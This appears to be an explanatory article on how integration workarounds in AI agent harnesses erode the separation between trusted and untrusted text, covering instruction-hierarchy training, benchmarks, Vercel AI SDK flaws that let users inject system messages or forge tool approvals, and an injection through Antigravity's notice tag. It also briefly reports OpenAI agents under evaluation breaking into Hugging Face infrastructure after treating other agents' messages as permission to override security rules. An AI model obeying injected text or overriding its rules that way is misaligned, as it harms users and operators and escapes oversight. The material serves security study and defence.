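# How integration workarounds erode privilege separation in AI agent software

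## How agent software is meant to separate trusted from untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands, search the web, and send messages on someone's behalf. Developers call this software the harness. It assembles the text the model receives (the context), runs the tools the model calls, and applies permission rules. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known agents for programming.

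Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, bug reports and downloaded documents, comes from people its user has never met. This material reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does, and some of it may be worded as an instruction. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Developers guard against it by keeping trusted instructions apart from everything else and by checking risky actions before they run. Ordinary integration work can erode both protections. To get a model working with a new provider, tool or data source, a developer may use a workaround, which here means a change to where text enters the context or to which checks an action goes through.

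The idea, privilege separation, comes from operating-system security. A programmer splits a program into parts with different rights, so that the part that handles untrusted input can do little damage if an attacker takes it over. In OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to a remote computer, a process with almost no rights handles data from the network, and a small privileged process carries out the few operations that need more rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the boundary between them.

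### Labels inside the context, checks outside the model

Agents have two counterparts to this arrangement, and the weaker one is a set of labels inside the context. The harness divides the text into messages and labels each with a role, which tells the model what kind of source the text came from. OpenAI (2025) defined five roles in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. System messages come from OpenAI itself, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program such as a code runner.

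Each role has a trust level, which is how much authority its text has to direct the model. Three levels are enough for most comparisons: system or developer text at the top, user text below it, and tool text at the bottom. Providers train their models to follow higher-level instructions over lower-level ones when the two conflict, a rule called the instruction hierarchy. The operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, go at the highest level that an application can normally write to.

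Models learn to follow roles through training and do so imperfectly, whereas a kernel blocks a forbidden operation whatever the process attempts. A role also doesn't prove who wrote a text. Under OpenAI's definitions, the application sets the role, never the model. The user role doubles as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and developers may submit assistant messages that no model generated. A role therefore identifies a text's source only if the harness assigned it correctly.

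The other counterpart is the enforcement layer, which is code outside the model that can stop an action. It may be a prompt that asks the user for approval, a rule that forbids certain commands, or a sandbox that limits what commands can do, for example by blocking network access. Codex can run in a sandbox, and when a command needs permissions the sandbox doesn't grant, a second model can review the request in place of the user. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this automatic review works. The reviewer receives the proposed command and a transcript of the session. It allows low-risk actions and those the user clearly asked for, and it blocks high-risk actions that nobody requested. In Codex, the reviewer can also open files, such as a test script that is about to run. In Claude Code, the reviewer cannot inspect the script, and the transcript leaves out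 the working model's messages.

These layers depend on the context to different degrees. A sandbox without network access blocks a connection no matter what the model has read. An automatic reviewer uses the role labels to work out what the user authorised, so an error in the labels can mislead it as well.

OpenAI's guidance on designing agents to resist prompt injection gives a reason for having both protections, based on a distinction from conventional security analysis. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). Roles are meant to weaken the source, and enforcement layers guard the sink. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists several safeguards of the second kind for dots, the company's always-on agents: each has its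 own computer, users can set custom rules, and a separate check comes before the agent acts.

### One request through the agent loop

To illustrate message types, He and colleagues use the example of a programmer who asks Codex to run a project's tests. The request passes through five steps.

1. The harness supplies the system prompt, which tells the model that it is Codex, a coding agent that shares a workspace with the user. The vendor wrote this text, and it has authority at the system level. A message at this level also lists the available tools and explains how to call them.
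2. The programmer types the request. It enters as a user message and ranks below the system prompt.
3. The model generates a reply that contains a tool call, here the command `npm test`. Under the October 2025 Model Spec the model's own messages have no authority, and the call is only a proposal. The harness applies its permission rules, asks for approval where the rules require it, and runs the command.
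4. The command reports that a test has failed, and the harness returns this output to the model as a tool result. A test program printed the words, but anyone who contributed to the project may have chosen them. The text has no authority.
5. The harness calls the model again with everything so far. The model reads about the failure and sets out to find the cause, which begins another round. The loop ends when the model marks its turn as finished.

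Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write the loop as two equations:

Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; T)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

In round *i*, the model M reads the context Cᵢ and selects some tools Tᵢ from the full set T. The harness executes them in the environment E and adds the output to the context for the next round. This description treats all text in the context alike, whether it comes from a web page or the system prompt. Li and colleagues therefore refine it by treating the context as the product of many context sources. A context source is any file, setting, message or piece of metadata whose content the harness gives to the model. Each source has content, a role at which it enters the context, and a scope, which may be a single session, one project or everything the user does with the agent on that machine.

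The harness rebuilds the context for every call to the model, so it also reassigns the roles each time. Text that correctly had the role of a tool result in one call can have a different role in the next.

### How three providers represent the levels

Providers name these slots differently, so a harness that supports several providers has to translate the names. The table follows the mapping by He and colleagues.

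| Interface | System or developer level | User level | Tool level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | system and developer messages | user messages | tool messages |
| OpenAI Responses | system and developer messages | user messages | `function_call_output` items |
| Anthropic Messages | system instructions | ordinary content in user messages | `tool_result` blocks in user messages |
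| Google Gemini Interactions | `system_instruction` | `user_input` | `function_result` items |

In the Anthropic row, tool output belongs to a user message because Anthropic's interface has no separate message role for tools. When Claude calls a tool, the call appears as a `tool_use` block in an assistant message, and the output comes back as a `tool_result` block in a user message. The block's type distinguishes the output from what the user typed, so He and colleagues place it at the tool level. The separation would fail if a harness copied the output into the ordinary text of the user message. Anyone auditing a harness for Claude has to check the type of each block as well as the role of the message, because checking the role alone would raise a false alarm at every tool call.

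### What authority tool output and quoted text have

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sets out a procedure for finding the instructions that apply. The model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes.

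OpenAI's order of authority starts with root, the fixed rules that no message can override. System, developer and user instructions follow, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context can override even without an explicit instruction. The lowest category, "No Authority", covers assistant and tool messages, as well as quoted text, images and attachments inside any other message. Instructions found there "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

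Quoted text in this sense includes anything in quotation marks, in data formats such as JSON or XML, or in special blocks for untrusted text. OpenAI strongly advises developers to wrap untrusted data in one of these ways, because a model may otherwise have great difficulty telling an injected instruction from the developer's own. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer asks the model whether a quoted blog comment is spam, and the correct answer is yes even though the comment includes a line telling language models that it is not.

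A text's authority comes from its container, so if a harness puts text in the wrong container, a well-trained model will treat it as having that container's authority.

The default also has exceptions. An unquoted instruction can delegate authority, within limits, to quoted text or tool output. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its customer-service model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but ignore anything there that would change the substance of its behaviour. The model should then adopt the customer's preferred sign-off but still refuse free shipping. An October 2025 clarification, recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, also lets models treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The usual case is a coding assistant that follows its project's AGENTS or README file. OpenAI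 asks the model to consider how much the user is likely to know about a source and control it. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust.

Pasted text is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. A user may copy an article into a message without quotation marks and overlook an instruction at the end of it. Because the instruction is in the user's message, it appears to come from the user, though someone else wrote it. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as quoted, and ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

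The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, OpenAI's term for its order of authority. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the two texts and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. The 2025 rule is therefore probably still a fair guide to the default for tool output, but the details of its exceptions may have changed.

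Anthropic sets out its expectations for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. He et al. describe Claude's hierarchy of principals, the parties whose instructions it should weigh, as related to OpenAI's chain of command but explicitly not strict, so a higher rank does not settle every conflict by itself. In their reading, both companies' rules limit how far a text may direct the model based on where the text appears to the model to come from.

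Rules of this kind constrain the model but not the harness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, where memory, monitoring and policy enforcement also matter. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training can lag behind a revision and can never cover every situation.

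### Two kinds of erosion

A workaround can weaken the separation by giving text more trust than its source warrants, as when the content of a web page ends up in a user message or a tool's output ends up in the system prompt. It can also let an action skip a check, as when a command runs outside the sandbox or the approval prompt never appears. One change can cause both problems, but a developer has to fix them differently, by moving the text back to the trust level its source warrants in the first case and restoring the check in the second.

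He and colleagues rank text in three levels, tool < user < system-effective, where system-effective text is any text that can constrain an ordinary user task. A piece of text's origin level is the level at which it first enters the agent, and the harness assigns it a level again each time it builds a context. They define escalation as the assignment of a level higher than the origin level. For example, a file returned by a reading tool starts at the tool level, so it escalates if the harness later presents its content as a user message. Li and colleagues define their version by source, as attacker-controlled content passing, in the same or similar wording, from a source with a lower role to one with a higher role.

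He and colleagues measure how far a text's privilege rises above the level at which it first entered. If a harness inserts a stranger's text straight into the system prompt, their measure registers no rise, because the text started at the highest level. This baseline is too lenient for integration faults, since text is often misplaced on entry. A better measure would compare the slot's privilege with that of the people who could write the text. That comparison requires provenance, the record of where the text originally came from, and a role label is a poor substitute for it.

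A model that disobeys its hierarchy is a separate problem. In ordinary prompt injection, the harness correctly delivers a web page as a tool result, but the model follows an instruction in it. He and colleagues also treat role confusion as separate, where text imitates the formatting of a more trusted role and the model misreads the boundary. Better training could in principle fix either failure, because the text is still in the tool slot. Once the harness has moved the text to the user or system slot, even a model that obeys the hierarchy perfectly will follow that text, and training the model to respect roles more strictly makes matters worse. Likewise, a skipped check is missing whether or not the model ever proposes something harmful.

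### What counts as evidence of a workaround

An investigator needs the request that the harness actually sent, or the code that built it, to tell these failures apart. He and colleagues determine origin levels from captured requests, session histories, prompt-assembly code and tests of the harness, and do not infer them from file extensions. Li and colleagues analyse a harness's source code to find its context sources and their roles, then run the harness to confirm the result. For a skipped check, the comparable evidence is the path an action takes through the code and the change that later fixed the flaw.

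Code can show that retrieved text sits in a user message, but not why the developer put it there. The developer may have been getting round a provider's restriction, copying an example from the documentation, or not thinking about trust at all. OpenAI's guidance could also have led developers to such choices innocently. It describes the user role as a catch-all for data, which invites them to put retrieved text there, and its allowance for AGENTS files gives them a reason to treat a project file as more than tool output. Calling a change a workaround therefore requires a record of its purpose, such as an issue reporting that a provider rejects a certain order of messages, or a commit message, document or advisory that explains the change.

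Records of why developers made these design choices are scarce. Li and colleagues found that prominent agents often use proprietary or opaque designs to assemble their context, and outsiders rarely see the discussions behind closed code. Open-source projects publish their history, but many commit messages describe the change without giving the reason, and security advisories focus on the affected versions, the impact and the fix. Without a stated reason, misplaced text or a missing check is still a design fault with measurable effects, but any account of the motive would be a guess.

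## Experiments on how much a role label changes what a model does

Text in the wrong slot does extra harm only if the slot changes what the model does with it. Take an instruction that a stranger wrote on a web page, which a harness should deliver as tool output but wrongly labels a user message. The cost of the mistake is the difference between two probabilities:

cost of the wrong label = P(model follows it | user label) − P(model follows it | tool label)

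If models ignored roles, the two probabilities would be equal and a wrong label would do no harm. If models obeyed the hierarchy perfectly, the second probability would be zero, so correct placement would be enough to stop prompt injection and a wrong label would do the most harm possible. Most experiments set a higher-level instruction against a lower-level one and count how often the model follows the higher-level one. When the lower-level instruction is in tool output, the result is evidence about the second probability but not the first.

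### How developers train the hierarchy into a model

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, because the models often gave text from untrusted sources the same priority as the system prompt. To address this, they fine-tuned a model on examples of how to respond when a prompt combines instructions from different privilege levels.

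When instructions are compatible, the model should follow all of them. Training only on conflicting instructions could have taught it to ignore everything below the system prompt. To build a compatible example, the researchers split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts (write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines) and put the parts at different levels. The target was the response to the complete request. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower one, or a refusal if there was no other way to proceed. For web browsing, a second model inserted instructions into search results, and the target was still the response to the clean results.

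Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained the same way without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data, such as injections through tools other than a browser. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. In this version, the model was supposed to ignore any instruction in tool output, without the exceptions that OpenAI later made for project files.

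Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a reward for good ones, is a more direct way to train the same behaviour. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a version from OpenAI that starts from a formal statement of the rule. Number the roles from the top: system, developer, user, tool. Let Aᵢ be the set of responses that role *i*'s instructions allow, and let B₀ be all possible responses. Then, for each role in turn:

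Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Aᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for French, the model should do both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, the two instructions conflict, and the model should follow the system message. This rule assumes the role labels are correct, so a stranger's text with a system label would override the user's request.

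Each training task has a higher-level instruction, such as a word that the answer must contain, and a short Python program that checks the answer. A second model writes the conflicting lower-level message and adapts it as the trained model improves. The reward depends only on whether the answer satisfies the higher-level instruction. The tasks are easy by design, so a low reward should reflect a failure to respect the hierarchy rather than a lack of skill. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. Without those tasks in training, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

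With the full set, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness on a static internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but people who could keep revising their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. A score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The latest training result, from October 2026, concerns the variety of conflicts in the training data. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals (what to accomplish) and constraints (limits on how), and note that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA never include conflicts between two goals. They built 9,544 conflicts of this kind. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user's message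 tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct output is the user's message inside the tags, so the model has to treat the lower-level text as data.

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models to prefer the correct output to its opposite, and measured the result as a ratio:

conflict resistance = score with a conflicting instruction ÷ score without one

Across four benchmarks, some of which put injected instructions in tool results, this rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The researchers did not test attacks designed against the trained models. They cite a recent incident as motivation for the work. OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of those agents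 had taken messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

*HIPO* (2026) trains on equal numbers of conflicting and compatible examples to prevent overcaution. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also lists changes to the model's architecture that encode the role of each piece of text directly in the input. But *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) documents reasoning models that correctly identify which instruction takes priority and then violate it. One wrote that its answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

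### IHEval and Control Illusion

Two benchmarks from February 2025 measured how models from several companies handled conflicts between levels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, assembled 3,538 examples in nine tasks, which cover formatting rules, language tasks such as translation, the protection of a password, and tool use. Each task comes in three settings. The reference setting puts everything in a single user message, the aligned setting spreads compatible instructions over several roles, and the conflict setting adds a lower-level instruction that contradicts the main one. The score always reflects how well the model carried out the main instruction. Of the 13 models tested, these six show the pattern:

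| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o's score dropped the least, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. It still fell from 94.0 to 62.5 on tasks where the tool output contained an injected instruction. When instructions conflicted, models were more likely to follow a strictly worded one, whatever its level in the hierarchy. Stating the hierarchy in the system message made little difference.

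Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested simpler conflicts. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system message and its opposite in the user message, then swapped them, which made 1,200 test prompts. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen2.5. Given one requirement alone, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the requirements conflicted, Qwen followed the one in the system message in only 9.6% of responses on average, and GPT-4o mini, the best of the six, did so in 45.8%.

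These figures probably understate how much role labels affect the models. The system message always comes first, so a preference for the latest instruction would produce the same pattern. Explicit wording had a larger effect than the message's role. When Geng and colleagues numbered the requirements and stated in the user message which one took precedence, GPT-4o's rate rose from 47.0% to 75.1% and the larger Llama's from 14.2% to 79.7%.

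### Results for newer models

Neither benchmark's original results include a model newer than late 2024. Researchers have since run IHEval on newer but small models. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-8B on the tool-use tasks. When instructions conflicted, the model scored 4.4% without reasoning and 26.6% with it. Hierarchy training combined with a reminder of the rule raised the score to 38.7%. The trained model scored 84.2% when there was no conflict.

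The closest equivalent for frontier models is a test from the security company HiddenLayer. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, through 2,323 conflict scenarios. In some of these, the model chooses its own tool calls in a simulated environment. On average, models followed system instructions over users' requests in 84.6% of cases, and followed users' tasks over instructions in tool output in 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and a model that resisted conflicting user requests well did not always resist instructions in tool output.

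The results also varied by kind of instruction, which the averages don't show. Several models resisted injected instructions to take unauthorised actions better than injected instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. Among system instructions, models complied least with restrictions on which tools they could call. Forbidding a tool in the system prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a permission rule in the harness.

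A harness also has many more sources than roles, so a developer might write priorities into the text. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from IHEval's) tests how well this works. In its 853 tasks, each competing instruction carries a numbered tag, with up to 12 levels, and the lowest number wins. A coding task might include one instruction to indent with tabs and another to use two spaces. To pass, a model has to follow every winning instruction and write code that works.

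Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models at 42.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. All-or-nothing marking keeps these scores low. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. When the researchers switched to tags in which the highest number wins, shifting the numbers slightly without changing their order flipped up to 17.1% of a model's results between pass and fail, even though such a shift should not matter.

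All the conflicts in this benchmark occur within a single message, so the low scores reflect how models handle priority tags, not role labels. The scores still suggest that training on a few fixed roles doesn't carry over to finer distinctions that a harness adds.

### Whether models recognise a source by its label

A model can break the hierarchy either because it disregards a role or because it misjudges which role a text has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for misjudged roles inside four open models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only from the effect of the markers.

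The researchers then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations. With the correct markers, users' messages registered strongly as user text. When the researchers relabelled the same messages as tool output, the classifier still gave user text a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and tool output never more than 20%. The models appear to infer who is speaking largely from how a text reads, and to rely less on the label when the two disagree. The classifier's probability also predicted how often a model obeyed an instruction placed in tool output. The label also mattered less than position for system text, and the later a passage came, the less it registered as system text.

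The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. A classifier of this kind also measures what a model represents, and a model could act on a label that it represents only weakly. Placement does have a modest effect on behaviour. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) moved instructions between system, user and tool positions in an experiment with 192 sessions. Position accounted for about 9% of the variation in compliance, and the content of the instruction mattered about four times as much. Compliance was lower for instructions in the tool position, at 26% against 55%.

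### Weak obedience and strong obedience

These results support two readings. If models obey role labels only weakly, a label is a poor boundary even when the harness assigns it correctly, and a developer who moves a web page from the tool slot to the user slot loses little protection. If models obey role labels strongly, the correct label protects well but a wrong one does more harm. He and colleagues report a case of this, in which Codex refused a request it had read as tool text and carried out the same request once the harness presented it as a user message.

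The evidence supports the first reading for models from 2024 and for many small open models now, but the second for the strongest models measured in 2026, those near the top of IH-Benchmark's range. Hierarchy training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in tool output while keeping it responsive to users, so a wrong label changes the model's behaviour more.

The first worry remains for these models in a weaker form. An average of 69.6% against tool output is far below what a security boundary requires, and attackers who could try as often as they liked got past OpenAI's trained model on 11.7% of tasks. These limits explain the interest in designs that do not rely on labels. The size of the second effect is less certain than its direction. Delegation changes the text around a request as well as its label, so the case from He and colleagues doesn't isolate the role, and the benchmarks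 count conflicts won without moving the same text from one role to another. A direct estimate for a frontier model would require changing only the label while keeping the text and its surroundings the same.

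## Vercel's AI SDK and the need to add instructions in mid-conversation

The AI SDK is an open-source library from the web-hosting company Vercel that lets developers call models from many providers through one interface. *ai is vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, a 2026 advisory from the security company Aikido, describes a flaw in the library's core package, `ai`, that could let the user of a chat application write system-level instructions. Vercel fixed the flaw in stages. The fix also restricted developers' ability to add instructions mid-conversation, which they had good reasons to do because information the model needs often reaches the application after the conversation has begun.

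### How a user's text could reach the system level

An application sends the model the whole conversation with every call. Some web applications keep that conversation in the user's browser, so when the user submits a message, the browser sends the full list of messages to the application's server, which passes it to the model.

The AI SDK provides functions for this last step, such as `generateText` and `streamText`. The developer supplies the conversation in a field called `messages` or `prompt`, and the standing instructions in a separate field, called `system` before version 7. A shared helper function, `standardizePrompt`, validates and standardizes the input. Up to version 6.0.169, it accepted system-role entries in the conversation without warning.

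Users can change what their browsers send. If the server forwarded the list unchanged, a system entry added by the user reached the model at the same trust level as the developer's instructions and could override them. Aikido rates the risk as medium and lists five affected functions, in every version from 0.0.1 onwards. The flaw mattered only in applications that forwarded a user's input this way. A server that kept the history itself and took only the text of the newest message from the browser was safe.

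The attacker here is the application's own user, which limits the harm. The user escapes the developer's restrictions, such as limits on topics or on when the model may use a tool. Aikido does not report how often an added system message changed a model's behaviour.

Vercel had recognised the risk before the advisory. In a source-code comment on system messages, it called the separate field "strongly preferred to increase the resilience against prompt injection attacks" and added that some providers don't support several system messages. It left the choice to developers. Vercel didn't explain in that comment or in the changelog entry for the repair why the helper accepted system entries, so there is enough evidence to call this a design fault but not a deliberate workaround.

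### When the SDK warns and when it rejects

Version 6.0.170 introduced an option called `allowSystemInMessages`. Setting it to `false` makes the SDK throw an error when it finds a system message in the conversation. Setting it to `true` makes the SDK accept the message silently, as before. By default, the SDK issues a warning but still sends the message to the model, according to Vercel's changelog. Vercel documents the same default for version 5, although Aikido lists no fixed release before 6.0.170.

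Aikido advises upgrading. For an application that forwards message history from the browser, upgrading to 6.0.170 produces a warning but leaves the user's system message in place. The developer also has to set the option to `false` or remove system entries before calling the SDK.

The default is harder to establish for `ToolLoopAgent`, the SDK's ready-made agent, which calls a model and its tools in a loop. Version 6.0.188 added the same option to the agent. According to the release note, Vercel's *ai@6.0.188*, leaving the option unset means rejection, and a comment in the agent's settings also lists the default as `false`. But in version 6.0.199, Vercel's comments on the shared functions still describe a warning rather than a rejection.

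| Version | `generateText`, `streamText` and similar functions, option unset | `ToolLoopAgent`, option unset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6.0.169 | Accept silently (no option yet) | No option yet |
| 6.0.170 to 6.0.187 | Accept with a warning | No option of its own |
| 6.0.188 to 6.0.199 | Accept with a warning | Reject, according to the release note |
| 7.0 | Reject | Reject |

The same wording appears in Vercel's *ai@7.0.0-canary.149*, the note for a pre-release of version 7, where rejection is the default throughout. The version 6 note may therefore describe version 7's behaviour by mistake. The documentation doesn't settle this, so a developer who relies on rejection in a version 6 agent should set the option to `false` explicitly.

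Version 7 made rejection the default and renamed the separate field `instructions`. Vercel's current documentation, *Prompts*, advises that in most cases only trusted code on the server should set system instructions, through that field. According to Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0*, rejection can break older saved chats that contain system messages. Developers can set `allowSystemInMessages` to `true` for those chats, but Vercel warns them to do so only if users cannot submit or edit the messages.

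Storing a chat in the server's own database doesn't meet that condition. If the server saved whatever the browser sent, the stored chat may include a system message written by the user, and the setting would pass it to the model with full authority. The developer needs a record of who wrote each system message.

By May 2026, at least one project had changed its code in response to the warning. Moskize91 (2026), in *fix*, cited the warning when moving the system messages at the start of a conversation into the separate field. This is sound if the server wrote those messages. If the application receives them from a browser, the same change would silence the warning but leave the user's text at the system level, because the SDK checks which field the text is in, not who wrote it.

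### Other parts of a history that a client can forge

Even after rejecting system messages, an application can't trust the rest of the message history a browser sends. The user can alter assistant messages and tool results just as easily, which led to a second fault in the AI SDK.

Some tools need a person's approval before they run. When a conversation resumed after an approval, the SDK reconstructed the approved tool calls from the client's copy of the history and ran them. It didn't check the arguments against the tool's schema (the definition of what input the tool takes) or check again whether the tool needed approval. According to Vercel's *ai@6.0.202*, a client could therefore forge an approved call and have the server run a tool without a person's approval, using arguments the client chose. Like the excessive trust given to forged system messages, this fault came from treating the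 client's copy of the history as the server's own.

Version 6.0.202 validates the arguments and rechecks whether the tool needs approval. If the developer has configured a secret key, the SDK also verifies an HMAC signature on the approval. Only someone with the key can compute this signature, so a client cannot sign an approval it made up.

The separate instructions field also had a weakness. A developer can build an agent's instructions from a template that the application fills in for each call, and can declare a schema to limit the values. Before version 6.0.171, `ToolLoopAgent` never applied that schema, so unchecked values went into any template that used them. A filter on message roles would not catch these values, because the template puts them directly into the trusted instructions field.

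### Why applications add instructions after the start

A user may change their name or settings halfway through a chat, and the application then needs to tell the model. A developer asked about this on a forum about the AI SDK, in a thread titled *Can I send system role messages mid-conversation?* The reply, which appears to be machine-written but quotes the SDK's code, said the SDK's types allowed such messages but some providers' adapters threw an error.

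Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives examples from longer agent sessions. Files may change on disk while the agent works, the user may switch on automatic approval, or the agent may have nearly used up its budget of tokens, the units in which models process text. An operator may also want to add a rule after dozens of turns, such as one requiring a safer way of writing database queries.

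The application could put any of these notices in a user message, and the model would usually act on it. But the notice would then have only the user's authority, so the user could override it. A spending limit or security rule should hold even if the user asks for something else, so the developer has a legitimate reason to want a higher trust level for it.

One way to get that level is to change the standing instructions. In the AI SDK, a developer can supply a function, `prepareStep`, that returns new instructions before any step of the agent's loop. In version 6 they apply only to that step, while in version 7 they stay in force until the function returns others. This keeps trusted text in the trusted field, and nothing from the browser has to go there.

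This method can be expensive because of prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its earlier processing when a new request begins with the same text as a previous one. Anthropic compares requests in a fixed order, with tool definitions first, then the system field, then the messages. The beginning of the new request has to match exactly, byte for byte. Suppose that the application has already sent *n* messages and wants to add an instruction *s*:

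Previous request: tools, system, m₁, …, mₙ

Instruction added to the system field: tools, system + s, m₁, …, mₙ

Instruction added at the end: tools, system, m₁, …, mₙ, s

Editing the system field changes the request near its beginning, so Anthropic has to reprocess the system prompt and the entire conversation. If the application adds the instruction at the end instead, Anthropic can read everything before it from the cache and process only the addition.

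A pull request for Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests on to model providers, addresses the same problem. For Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosted models, the gateway moved every system or developer message into the system field at the top of the request, wherever it had stood in the conversation. Claude Code adds reminders in mid-conversation, so each reminder changed the start of the request, and the cache then covered only the original system prompt and the tools. In *fix(bedrock): inline mid-conversation system messages to preserve prompt cache*, mickgvirtu proposes leaving the messages in place for Anthropic's models, with the stated aim of preserving the cache.

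### Notices in tagged text

A harness can also write its notice as ordinary text in a message that the provider already accepts, and mark it with a tag that the system prompt defines. This keeps the cache intact and works with any provider, whatever its rules on roles. Some of the harnesses that Li and colleagues studied wrap loaded content in their own opaque syntax.

Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, used such a tag when it came out in November 2025. Its system prompt stated that "ephemeral messages" from the system, not the user, would appear in the conversation inside this tag. It instructed the model to follow them strictly without acknowledging them.

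AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces a security researcher's account of what went wrong. Antigravity didn't remove the tag from web pages that its agent fetched, so a page could include a notice that looked like the application's own. Injected instructions sometimes worked without the tag and worked every time with it, though the researcher doesn't give the number of attempts. In the demonstration, the user still had to accept the agent's change to a file, but users could turn such reviews off in Antigravity's settings and let terminal commands run automatically. The instruction not to acknowledge these messages made an attack harder to notice.

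The researcher reported the problem on 19 November, the day after finding it. Google replied the next day that this was "Intended Behavior" and pointed to a known issue about injected instructions that leak data. The researcher thought that issue was somewhat different because the new finding concerned tool calls, and published an account on 25 November that mentions no fix.

A tag of this kind cannot prove who wrote a notice, because anyone who can write the notice's content can also write the tag. In a request to a provider, the role is in a separate field from the content, so nothing a stranger writes on a web page can change the role of the tool result that contains it. Keeping the tag secret offers little protection, as the researcher extracted part of Antigravity's system prompt within minutes of first using the product.

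Stricter hierarchy training would not fix this, because Antigravity's system prompt gave authority to a pattern of characters regardless of who wrote them. Such a tag also looks official, which may add to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

The researcher recommends that applications strip special tags from untrusted input. This helps if the harness strips them from every context source, including files, tool output and web pages. A harness could also put a random code in each tag and change it every session to make the tag harder to guess. But the model would still have to compare the codes, and nothing would force it to do so reliably. Vercel's signed approvals give better protection because ordinary code verifies the signature before the tool runs.

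### Anthropic's system messages inside the conversation

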